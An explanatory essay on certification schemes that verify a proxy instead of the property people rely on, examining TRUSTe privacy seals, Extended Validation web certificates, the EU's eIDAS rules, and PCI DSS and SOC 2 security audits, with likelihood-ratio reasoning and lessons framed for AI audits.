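# Certificates that verify the wrong property, and what AI audits can learn from them

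## What a certificate states and what people take it to mean

A certificate is a statement by a certifier that a product, an organisation or a process meets stated criteria. Examples include the safety marks on coffee pots, the privacy seals on some websites, and the document a company frames in its lobby after an auditor has approved its quality procedures. Governments have begun to consider certificates for artificial intelligence (AI). *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), suggests that a voluntary certification scheme could help buyers navigate the AI market if it was rigorous and independent enough.

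An accurate certificate can still mislead when the property the certifier examined (the checked property) differs from the one that people who use the certificate want to know about (the property relied on). For example, a shopper who sees a privacy seal may conclude that a website is honest, when the certifier confirmed only that the site has a privacy policy.

### Who does what

A standard-setter writes the criteria. The best known is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes standards for quality management, environmental management and much else. ISO does not certify anyone, and it forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

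A certifier checks a product or company against a standard through testing, inspection or an audit of records, and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks the certifier's competence and independence. The certified party applies for the certificate and usually pays for it, which gives the certifier a commercial reason to be lenient. The people who rely on the certificate, such as shoppers, hospital buyers or regulators, seldom chose the certifier and may never have seen the standard.

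Electrical equipment in American workplaces shows how the roles fit together. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), the equipment must meet safety requirements under the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA leaves testing and certification to private laboratories, which it recognises and audits, and workers use the certified products.

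*The ABC's of the U.S. Conformity Assessment System* (Breitenberg, 1997), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that an accredited certifier is capable of following certain procedures correctly. Accreditation does not guarantee that the certifier followed them for every product, and it is optional in many fields.

### Why certifiers check proxies

Certificates exist because buyers cannot check for themselves. Breitenberg's example is an aircraft part that must withstand a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. Nobody can tell by looking whether the part meets that requirement, and few buyers own the equipment to test it.

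The certifier has a milder version of the same problem. The property the buyer cares about may be slow, expensive or impossible to observe directly, so the certifier looks for a proxy that is easier to check. For example, a buyer of water pipes wants pipes that will not burst. A standard can set the pressure a pipe must survive, or it can require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which is easy to measure. Breitenberg prefers the pressure standard in principle, because it leaves manufacturers free to use steel or any other material that works, but concedes that such standards are harder to write and compliance is harder to establish.

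Cost has the same effect. Testing every item gives the most assurance but usually costs the most, and it isn't an option when the test destroys the item. Many certifiers therefore test only a few units made before full production. A test should also give the same result when the laboratory repeats it or another laboratory runs it, which favours properties that can be measured over those that have to be judged.

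Defensibility is another motive, though the evidence for it is more indirect. Breitenberg lists protection in liability proceedings among the reasons laboratories and certifiers seek accreditation, and adds that most certifiers refuse legal responsibility for the quality or safety of what they certify. A written criterion and a test report are presumably easier to defend to an angry applicant or a judge than an opinion that the applicant seemed untrustworthy.

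There is nothing discreditable about checking a proxy, which is often the only thing anyone can check at a price anyone will pay. But the choice affects the organisations being examined. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, found that institutions were adopting quantitative performance measures in order to become "auditable", according to the LSE's account of the research. The measures served the auditors' convenience, and they changed how the institutions worked.

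### Four ways to fail the reader

A certificate can let down the person who relies on it in four ways.

1. The certifier checks another property. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot and a standard that covers only the cord. The heating element can be lethal and the pot will still pass.
2. The certifier checks the right property under the wrong conditions, on the wrong part of the business or at the wrong date. A test of preproduction units gives no information about the units that leave the factory a year later. Software makes this worse because it changes all the time. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) includes the warning that the more detailed a certification is, the sooner it may go out of date.
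3. The statement on the certificate is false. The certifier skipped the test, misread the result or lied about it.
4. The reader infers more than the certificate states. Breitenberg warns that where a certifier has evaluated only flammability, say, the buyer needs to be told so, or the mark will attract more reliance than it deserves.

A false statement on a certificate is fraud or error, and the law has familiar ways of dealing with both. The other failures are harder to deal with because everyone involved may have told the truth.

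In practice, certifiers checking the wrong property and people reading too much into the certificate tend to occur together. With the coffee pot, one can blame the standard for omitting the heating element or the buyer for ignoring the small print. The distinction matters mostly for deciding what to fix. Either the certifier starts testing heating elements, or the mark has to say "cord only" in letters that people will read.

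### The likelihood ratio

How much a certificate tells its reader is something one can put a number on. The likelihood ratio compares how often things with the desired property hold the certificate with how often things without it do:

likelihood ratio = P(certificate | property present) / P(certificate | property absent)

The vertical bar means "given". Doctors use the same ratio to interpret diagnostic tests, and the rule for applying it, which appears in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, is a form of Bayes' theorem:

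odds after seeing the certificate = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 80 of 100 websites are honest, so the odds of honesty are 4 to 1. A certifier gives its seal to 40 of the 80 honest sites and 10 of the 20 dishonest ones. Half of each group has the seal, so the ratio of the honest sites' rate to the dishonest sites' rate is 1. Of the 50 sites with the seal, 40 are honest, so the odds are still 4 to 1 and the reader has learned nothing from the seal. A ratio of 10 would have raised the odds to 40 to 1, and a ratio below 1 would have made the seal a reason for suspicion.

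All 50 of those seals could be accurate if they attest to something that honest and dishonest sites do equally often, such as posting a privacy policy. A certificate has a separate likelihood ratio for each property that somebody might want to know about, so the same seal can be good evidence of one property and worthless as evidence of another.

### The TRUSTe privacy seals

Real figures of this kind are rare, because someone has to find out which certified parties actually have the property. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, did this for TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites. The sample was about half a million of the most visited sites, according to a large American internet provider. To judge each site, Edelman used SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems entered a fresh email address into each web form they found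 and counted the junk mail that followed. The systems also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Odds of a trustworthy site |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe-certified | 874 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Not certified | 515,309 | 13,148 | 39.2 |
| All sites | 516,183 | 13,198 | 39.1 |

Of the sites TRUSTe had certified, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. So few sites had a seal that the share for all sites was also 2.5%, which puts the odds that a site was trustworthy at 39 to 1. TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A reader who learned that a site had the seal should therefore have lowered the odds that it was trustworthy to about 17.5 to 1.

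The effect is small. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were fine, and *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale for medical tests on which a ratio between 0.2 and 0.5 counts as a small decrease in likelihood. Still, people sold, bought and displayed the seal as a reason for more trust, even though certified sites were slightly less trustworthy in these data.

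TRUSTe's customers may have failed the automated test more often because they ran complicated commercial sites, which can fail in more ways than a static page can. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The association grew weaker but remained statistically significant.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the people its maker would most like to avoid. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 for used cars, where only the sellers know which cars are bad. In the case of seals, a famous, honest company gains little from having one because customers already trust it, while a site with something to hide gains a lot. Unless the certifier screens applicants strictly, dishonest sites will be over-represented among the seal's holders.

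Edelman thought TRUSTe's screening looked weak. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any of them required a member to change anything. Its membership seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 member sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 member sites in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

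BBBOnLine, a rival seal, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. In the same sample, 284 of its certified sites were trustworthy and 3 were not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. This fits the theory, but it is only a hint, because three sites is a tiny number and none of Edelman's regressions for BBBOnLine reached statistical significance. Strictness also had drawbacks. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

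A worthless seal can keep attracting buyers because, according to Edelman, some users are slow to learn to ignore it and others never do. The good names on the early list can then support the seal's reputation for years.

The label "untrustworthy" was itself a proxy. SiteAdvisor looked for spam, spyware and links to bad sites. By Edelman's own comparison, TRUSTe's rules did not restrict any of these. TRUSTe (2006) stressed this difference in its reply to an earlier version of the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and that software raised issues beyond the requirements for websites. It added that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its customer list because of a database error and had never held a seal. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

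TRUSTe said consumers could be confident that a certified site complied with its own privacy policy and offered informed notice and choice. This defense is valid but damaging, because a site could do both and still send its visitors large amounts of junk mail. The figure of 0.45 applies to freedom from spam and spyware, so it doesn't measure whether sites kept their privacy promises. Edelman did not calculate that ratio, and it may well have been above 1, though TRUSTe's record there was certainly not perfect. Edelman recounts that TRUSTe cleared Gratis Internet in 2004, and that New York's attorney general later accused the company of selling the details of 7.2 million users against its own policy. TRUSTe replied that it had publicly expelled the company before New York sued. Edelman holds that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, which is plausible, though the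 paper offers little direct evidence of what users thought.

TRUSTe's legal trouble was over a different issue. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that the company had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe claimed on its website that it recertified every holder of its privacy seals each year. According to the complaint, it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit organisation after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe admitted no wrongdoing and, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, estimated that it had missed fewer than 10% of the reviews. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order requiring TRUSTe to pay $200,000, keep fuller records of its work under the children's privacy rules and stop misrepresenting its certification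 process.

These were allegations of false statements, which a consumer-protection agency has clear powers to pursue. None of the terms that the FTC announced required TRUSTe to start checking for spyware or junk mail. If TRUSTe had carried out every annual review on time, it would have satisfied the FTC on that charge and could still have issued seals with a likelihood ratio of 0.45.

### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

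TRUSTe's seal, as a guide to safe websites, lacked what researchers who design tests call construct validity. This is the degree to which a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. A test can give the same result every time and still have very little construct validity, as when someone uses a bathroom scale to judge fitness. The same question of validity arises for the benchmarks that developers use to score AI models.

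A measure's validity can also decay. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure ever higher doesn't advance the real goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm.

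Goodhart's law is easy to confuse with adverse selection because either can lower a certificate's likelihood ratio to 1 or below. Adverse selection concerns who applies, as when spyware companies seek out the seal without changing their behavior. Under Goodhart's law, applicants do change, but only in the respects the certifier will check.

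## Extended Validation certificates for websites

TRUSTe's seals were pictures that websites put on their own pages. Companies called certificate authorities also issue most websites a more technical certificate, which the visitor's browser checks before opening an encrypted connection. In 2007 they introduced a premium version, Extended Validation (EV), and browsers marked the sites that bought it with a green address bar or with the site owner's name beside the address. Chrome and Firefox removed that display from the address bar in 2019, after their developers came to doubt that it protected anyone.

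### What the certificate authority checks

An ordinary certificate, called domain-validated, shows that its holder controls a domain name such as example.com. The applicant may only have to answer an email sent to an address on that domain, and the certificate authority does not ask who the applicant is. The certificate lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached example.com and that nobody can read the traffic on the way. A thief who registers examp1e.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l, can get a valid certificate for that address too.

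EV adds the identity of the organisation behind the site. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, published its first EV guidelines in June 2007. Their main purpose, as the trade group PKI Consortium (2019) quotes it, is to "identify the legal entity that controls a Web site". Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, list seven checks, in this order:

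1. The authority confirms that the applicant works for the organisation and has permission to buy the certificate.
2. It looks in government records to see that the organisation is legally registered and active.
3. It checks that the organisation has existed for at least three years, or asks for more documents if it hasn't. This step is meant to stop criminals from setting up a shell company for the purpose.
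4. It verifies a physical address in the country of registration.
5. It verifies that the organisation's telephone number works.
6. It checks that the organisation owns the domain.
7. It telephones the organisation's contact to confirm the application.

All this takes a few days to a few weeks and costs money. Netcraft's *Thousands short-changed by EV certificates that don't display correctly in Chrome* puts the price of an EV certificate from Symantec, then a large seller, at $995 a year, while another Symantec brand sold domain-validated certificates for $10.95.

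Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7 turned the whole address bar green for an EV site. Other browsers later showed the company's legal name, usually with a country code, to the left of the address.

A shopper looking at that bar wants to know whether this is the site they have in mind and whether the business behind it is honest. EV helps identify the site only if the shopper recognises the company's legal name. The personal finance site mint.com, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc." *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) points out that EV was never intended to verify that a certificate's holder is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe.

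The guidelines list fighting phishing, the use of fake copies of familiar sites to steal passwords or card numbers, as a secondary purpose. A fake bank should not be able to get an EV certificate in the real bank's name, so its address bar will not be green. This protects only visitors who remember that the real bank has a green bar and notice when it is missing.

### Did anyone notice?

*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested this in September 2006, when the green bar was new. Its 27 participants got to know the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then classified 12 sites as genuine or fraudulent. One group saw the green bar on genuine sites and read Microsoft's help file about it. Another saw the bar without explanation, and a control group never saw it. Some of the fakes had lookalike addresses such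 as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's for the w. Others contained a picture of an entire browser window, with its own address bar and padlock.

The green bar did not significantly help anyone to spot either trick, and nobody in the group without an explanation reported using its colour. Those who had read the help file were more likely to accept both real and fake sites, apparently because some of them expected the browser to warn them about every fake. A yellow "suspicious page" warning worked far better, reducing the rate at which lookalike addresses fooled participants from 48% to 11%. Each group had only nine people, and the public might have learned to use the bar eventually. But these participants, unlike ordinary shoppers, knew that they were looking for fakes.

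Researchers at Carleton University in Ottawa followed with two studies. In one, Jennifer Sobey and colleagues watched 28 people use a test version of Firefox 3, and none noticed its EV indicator. Half noticed a more prominent design, but few seemed to use it when making decisions. In the other, *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation SSL Certificates* (Biddle, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2009), 40 participants looked at the boxes that open when someone clicks on the padlock. When shown Internet Explorer's box for an EV site, 29 correctly answered that their data would be safe from interception, compared with 38 when shown a box in plainer words. So better wording helps people who have already opened the box, but the study did not test whether people notice a green bar.

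Thompson and colleagues all worked at Google, so they could test the indicator on people during ordinary browsing. From 15 to 28 January 2019, they switched it off for a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still had it. Each group contained millions of installations. If the indicator affected trust, users without it should have submitted fewer forms, entered fewer card details or left sooner.

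| Behaviour on EV sites | With the badge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per 100 page loads | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Card-number suggestions accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads started, per 100 page loads | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Page Info panel opened, per 100 page loads | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Page Info is the panel that opens when a user clicks the padlock or the badge. Users with the badge opened the panel about twelve times as often but did little once there, so they may have been curious or may have clicked the badge by accident because it is large.

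However, when Thompson and colleagues examined the 20 most visited EV sites separately, they found that users without the badge made noticeably fewer visits to five of them. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference remained statistically significant for one site, where users averaged 14.3 visits without the badge and 18.6 with it. No site showed a comparable increase. The pattern looks like more than chance, but the counts weren't adjusted for how much each group browsed overall, and a group that browsed a little less would produce the same pattern.

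A more serious limit is that everyone in the experiment was on a genuine site with the right address, where it was safe to continue. The experiment therefore imitates a fake site whose only flaw is the missing badge. With an actual fake site, the missing badge might prompt someone to check the address and find it wrong. But few people seem to check addresses carefully. In a related survey, the same researchers showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com, and 85% identified the site as Google.

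### "Stripe, Inc"

These studies all assume that an impostor can't get the badge. In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed how an impostor could get one legally. Stripe is a large payments company incorporated in Delaware. Each American state keeps its own company register, as Typewritten's *Final part of phishing with EV* explains, so a name taken in Delaware may be free elsewhere. Carroll incorporated a "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and bought an EV certificate for it from Comodo, one of the biggest certificate authorities.

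*Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes Carroll's account, in which incorporation cost $100 and the certificate $77. The work took less than an hour, and the certificate arrived about 48 hours after the company was formed. The check on a company's age was evidently not much of an obstacle. Apple's Safari browser made matters worse by showing an EV site's company name in place of its address (Willison, 2017), so an attacker with Carroll's certificate would not have needed a convincing address.

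Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018 even though every fact on it was true, then decided that this had been a mistake. The company, which now trades as Sectigo, apologised to Carroll in *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) and accepted that he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. In April another authority, GoDaddy, issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company and quickly revoked it too.

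*Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky* (Hardeman, 2018) began the argument that followed on a Mozilla mailing list over whether the certificate was misleading. Under the industry's rules, an authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it finds that any information in the certificate is "inaccurate or misleading". Wayne Thayer of Mozilla thought the certificate was misleading, so the authorities had been required to revoke it. Others answered that it correctly described a real company and that the authorities were wrong to revoke it. Hardeman replied that an entirely accurate statement can still mislead, because anyone who knows the name Stripe will think of the payments company.

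The authorities probably could not have fixed this within the existing scheme. DigiCert (2018), another large issuer, compared each application with its earlier EV certificates and held any that duplicated a name until the two parties resolved the conflict. But the company admitted that researchers could legitimately obtain certificates in famous names, and that its process for resolving disputes was not well defined. Ryan Sleevi, another participant in the mailing-list debate, raised the case of a small company that gets its certificate first and then loses it to a more popular company with the same name. An authority that refuses the smaller company is deciding which company the public has in mind rather than checking a register, and authorities had no rules for making that decision.

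Displaying more of the certificate might have helped if people read it. Thompson and colleagues also tested whether people notice the country code in the badge, showing 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one. Each badge had the right company name, with the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt logging in. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group mentioned something odd about it. One participant who noticed wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

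### How the browsers removed the badge

Apple acted first, in 2018, when Safari stopped showing the certified company's name and only coloured the address green. Chrome 77 followed on 10 September 2019 and moved the EV details into the Page Info panel. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained that the badge did not seem to lead users to make safer choices, that it took up valuable space, and that the names in it could be confusing. Its developers conceded that no single study proved the badge useless or beyond repair, and relied instead on the research as a whole.

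Mozilla announced the same change for Firefox 70, due on 22 October. *Intent to Ship* (Thayer, 2019) cited Carroll's demonstration and observed that nobody had made changes to address the problem in 18 months. Paul Wouters objected on the list that "relocate" was the wrong word for what amounted to removal. The Chrome experiment supports his objection, since users without the badge opened Page Info on about one EV page load in 5,000.

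### The sellers' reply

Certificate authorities had a lot of revenue at stake, but they also had a better statistical argument than TRUSTe did. Sectigo's *Mozilla's Announced Decision to Remove the Extended Validation UI Indicator* cites research from RWTH Aachen University on sites with certificates, which found that 7% of the benign sites and 0.4% of the phishing sites had EV certificates. The likelihood ratio was therefore 17.5, compared with about 0.45 for TRUSTe's seal. Sectigo also cites a February 2019 count of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites, none of which had an EV certificate.

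If these figures are right, an EV badge was good evidence that a site was not a phishing site. A missing badge was weak evidence that it was one, because 93% of benign sites had no EV certificate, compared with 99.6% of phishing sites. The likelihood ratio for a missing badge is 93 divided by 99.6, or about 0.93, which should hardly change anyone's mind about an unfamiliar shop. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rules in 2007 excluded sole proprietors and private individuals, so some honest traders could not have bought an EV certificate. A missing badge would have been much stronger evidence on a site that normally had one, such as PayPal, but Chrome's users continued anyway in that situation.

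It is also unclear why phishing was so rare on EV sites. The checks may have turned criminals away, or criminals may never have applied, since they had little reason to. A domain-validated certificate was free, Sectigo itself says that most phishing sites disappear within two days, and few victims would have noticed that the EV badge was missing. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many fraudsters applied and how many the certificate authorities refused, and Sectigo's essay doesn't give those figures.

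Sectigo's own account of the padlock's history suggests what could happen if criminals did see a benefit in EV. For years nearly all phishing sites were unencrypted, and experts told the public to look for the padlock. Then browsers began to label unencrypted sites "Not secure", and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began issuing free certificates. By 2019 at least half of phishing sites displayed the padlock. EV would probably hold up better because it requires a registered company and some paperwork, but the $177 Carroll spent is not much of a barrier to someone who expects to empty bank accounts.

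Sectigo sponsored a larger study by Saltaformaggio and Konte, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which favoured the sellers. Of 2,604,344 domains with EV certificates, they found 108 on blacklists, 271 in the network traffic of malicious software and 3 with links to people active on criminal forums. They concluded that the chance of an EV domain being associated with abuse was below 0.013%. Their 382 domains make up 0.0147% of the total, so they seem to have got a sign wrong in the significance test. The lack of a comparison group is a much bigger problem. Any blacklist contains only a fraction of the world's bad sites, and the study gives no rate for sites without EV certificates, so we can infer little about the certificate from the low rate among sites that had one.

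One of the three domains with criminal links belonged to the Bank of Montreal and looked like a victim of crime. Another, darktrade.biz, was a suspected Ponzi scheme with an expired EV certificate in the name of Dark Trade Limited. Phishing statistics would not include a business like that, because it doesn't impersonate anyone.

Sectigo also argued that an EV certificate gives the police a starting point for an investigation. This is reasonable, since the issuer has a company registration, an address and a telephone number on file, though the essay gives no example of a fraudster caught that way. It also depends on the issuer having carried out the required validation, and Helme, a security researcher, found that some had not. In any case, the police can read the certificate whether or not the browser displays it.

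Finally, Sectigo said that some users look at the badge and that browsers should not take it away from them. The Chrome data limit how many such users there could be. The confidence interval for form submissions allows for a fall of up to 0.3 per 100 page loads when the badge disappears, or about one submission in 145.

### The European Union brings identity back

European law has since gone in the opposite direction. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) revised eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identification and trust services. The new Article 45, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2024), requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates and display their identity data "in a user-friendly manner". These certificates link a site to a named person or organisation, much as EV does, and come from issuers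 with government-backed approval. Small browser companies are exempt for their first five years.

The fiercest objections to the law concerned browser makers' control over which certificate authorities they trust, rather than whether anyone would read the names. Each browser maker keeps a list of trusted authorities and can remove a careless one. An authority that issues a certificate to someone who doesn't control the domain can enable a spy to impersonate the site and read its traffic. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* reports concern that the law could compromise security by interfering with these lists. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) reports that security researchers and browser makers had made similar points in open letters, and that some supporters of the law called their arguments disinformation. The dispute continues, and Bitkom (2025), a German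 industry association, wants qualified issuers to be exempt from any obligation to join the browsers' own programmes.

A technical compromise may resolve much of the security objection. In March 2020, browser makers demonstrated a way to attach a verified identity to a website separately from the certificate that encrypts the connection, according to CCADB, the database they use to track certificate authorities. A browser could then show a name from a government-approved issuer while trusting only its own list for encryption. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) permits qualified certificates that are "bound to other certificates" and affirms that browser makers may secure web traffic by the means they think best.

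None of this fixes the weaknesses that made the EV badge fail. The law requires browsers to show the name, but visitors still have to notice it and know which name to expect. Names could also collide across countries, as Bramus remarked about EV.

Firefox 153 verifies and displays qualified certificates. It came out on 21 July 2026, according to MDN's *Firefox 153 release notes for developers* (2026). The Commission's technical standards apply later, from 6 January 2027.

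## Security compliance: PCI DSS and SOC 2

An Extended Validation certificate showed which company was behind a website, but not how it handled customers' card numbers. The card industry has a separate scheme for this, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Companies that sell software to other companies often use SOC 2, in which an accountant reports on the seller's security. Banks and corporate buyers want to know whether attackers will get at their data, but the assessors check only whether the company had certain safeguards in place.

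### The card industry's list

Visa led the work on the first version of PCI DSS in 2004, and two years later the five big card brands set up a council to run it. The standard applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) counted 851 separate controls in the 2016 version, including controls on firewalls, antivirus software and the storage of card numbers.

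To keep the account through which it takes card payments, a shop has to show its bank that it complies with PCI DSS. According to Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, every shop fills in a questionnaire about itself and pays a scanning company to probe its servers over the internet each quarter. Shops with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit, in which an assessor inspects systems and interviews employees. Shops with one to six million may need one, depending on the card brand or bank.

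Most merchants are too small to require a visit from an assessor. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive merchant questionnaire. The bank has to trust the merchant's answers to the rest.

### The accountant's report

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) has no fixed list of controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which created it, publishes general criteria, for example that a company restricts access to its systems. The company describes the controls it uses to meet these criteria, and an independent accounting firm tests those controls and gives an opinion. The resulting report is long and confidential, but sellers tend to summarize it as "SOC 2 compliant". Corporate buyers increasingly rely on these audits to judge a supplier's security, according to *SOC 2 Compliance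 Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026).

In a Type I SOC 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company had designed suitable controls as of a single date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type I report, the accountant confirms that the company has a sensible procedure for this. For a Type II report covering six months in which 60 people left, the accountant might pick 15 of them and look up when their accounts closed. If the company forgot three of the 60, the chance that the sample includes none of those three is

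(45 × 44 × 43) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.41

So about four times in ten, a conscientious accountant would find nothing wrong. A burglar needs only one of the three forgotten accounts.

Scope and date also limit what a report shows. The company decides which of its systems the report covers, and may leave out a product it acquired last year. Even the period covered by a Type II report may have ended months before a buyer reads it. An attacker can use any route into the company, including routes that none of the listed controls would block. It is useful to know that these controls existed and mostly worked between January and June, but that doesn't show that nobody will get in.

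### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had been recording card data as it crossed the company's network. Prosecutors later said the intruders had stolen about 130 million card numbers. The data was unencrypted on the internal network, which PCI DSS allowed because it required encryption only on public networks.

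Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, according to Stevens and colleagues, and thieves breached its systems that November. They got in with a refrigeration contractor's login details and took 40 million card numbers.

In March 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies, then restored it a few weeks later after a new assessment.

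Visa's claim may well have been true. An assessment describes a company at one time, and compliance can slip afterwards. Stevens and colleagues report that many organisations do their compliance work just before an audit and neglect it until the next one. An assessor told them that companies typically assign one or two people to compliance full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an audit.

But the reply makes the certificate useless before a breach. In October 2013 a bank could see that Target had passed, but not whether investigators would later decide that it had been non-compliant all along. If "compliant" means that investigators still judge a company compliant after a breach, then compliance may predict safety perfectly, but nobody can observe it in time. Heartland and Target both had certificates, and a certificate is all a bank can check in advance.

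The reply is also weak evidence that compliance works. Investigators examine breached companies far more closely than other companies, and they have 851 controls to check. If a company satisfies each control with a probability of 99.9% on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that it satisfies all of them is 0.999^851, or about 43%. On those assumptions, a thorough investigator would find most companies non-compliant on any day of the year, whether or not anyone had attacked them. To learn whether compliance protects companies, investigators would have to examine those that had not suffered a breach just as closely.

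### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning companies. They built a working online shop with a dummy payment system and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of these from outside, and under the council's rules 26 of the 29 had to be fixed before the shop could pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the council's approved list. They fixed only what each company told them to fix, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

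| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (shared technology) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners passed the shop while it still accepted passwords over an unencrypted connection. None found either of the planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a login form. Scanner 2, the best of the group, reported an SQL injection, but it was a false alarm caused by the shop's currency menu, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate.

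Some of these misses are forgivable, because flaws of this kind are hard to find from outside. Four general-purpose web scanners that the researchers tried on the missed flaws did little better. The scanners that found a serious flaw and passed the shop anyway are harder to excuse. For example, all six detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, but only two required a fix. The paper's main text concludes that five of the six broke the council's scanning rules, while its abstract says that all six did.

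These certificates were therefore wrong under the standard's own rules, which covered the unencrypted logins and the exposed database. A shop with either should have failed. The incentives are much the same as for TRUSTe, since the shop pays for the scan and wants to pass. The council told the researchers that it regularly warns or removes scanning companies after complaints from their customers, and that it keeps changing its own tests so that the companies can't learn them. Complaints seem a poor way to catch this problem, because few shops will complain that a scan was too easy to pass.

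The researchers then ran a less intrusive scanner of their own on 1,203 real websites that take card payments. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them non-compliant. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but did not confirm this for each one. The most common serious flaw, on 63% of the sites, was a failure to check that scripts loaded from elsewhere were unaltered. Thieves can use such a script to steal card details, but only if they first tamper with it. More alarming flaws were less common. Visitors could use an unencrypted connection on 14% of sites, and 5% left a database port open to the internet, though none of these still used the default database password.

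The study has no comparison group of uncertified shops, so it gives no likelihood ratio. Even with these poor results, certified shops could be much safer than uncertified ones.

### Flaws in the standard itself

Better scanners would bring shops closer to the standard, but Stevens and colleagues doubted the standard was good enough. They assumed an organisation followed every rule exactly and looked for ways it would still be insecure. Six researchers worked through three American standards line by line: PCI DSS, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, and a set of rules for power companies. They found 46 problems in PCI DSS, eight of them high-risk.

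PCI DSS covered only the part of a network that held card data, so a company with no security anywhere else could pass. An intruder could break into an unsecured machine and try to reach the card data from there.

To check whether a company was storing card numbers improperly, assessors examined a sample of its systems, even though card numbers follow a known format and software could search every machine for them. PCI DSS also required companies to correct weaknesses found in penetration tests (simulated attacks by hired experts) but set no deadline.

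Two rules even rewarded companies for doing less. They required assessors to run extra checks on companies that used certain security measures, such as automated monitoring, so companies without those measures avoided the checks and could not fail them.

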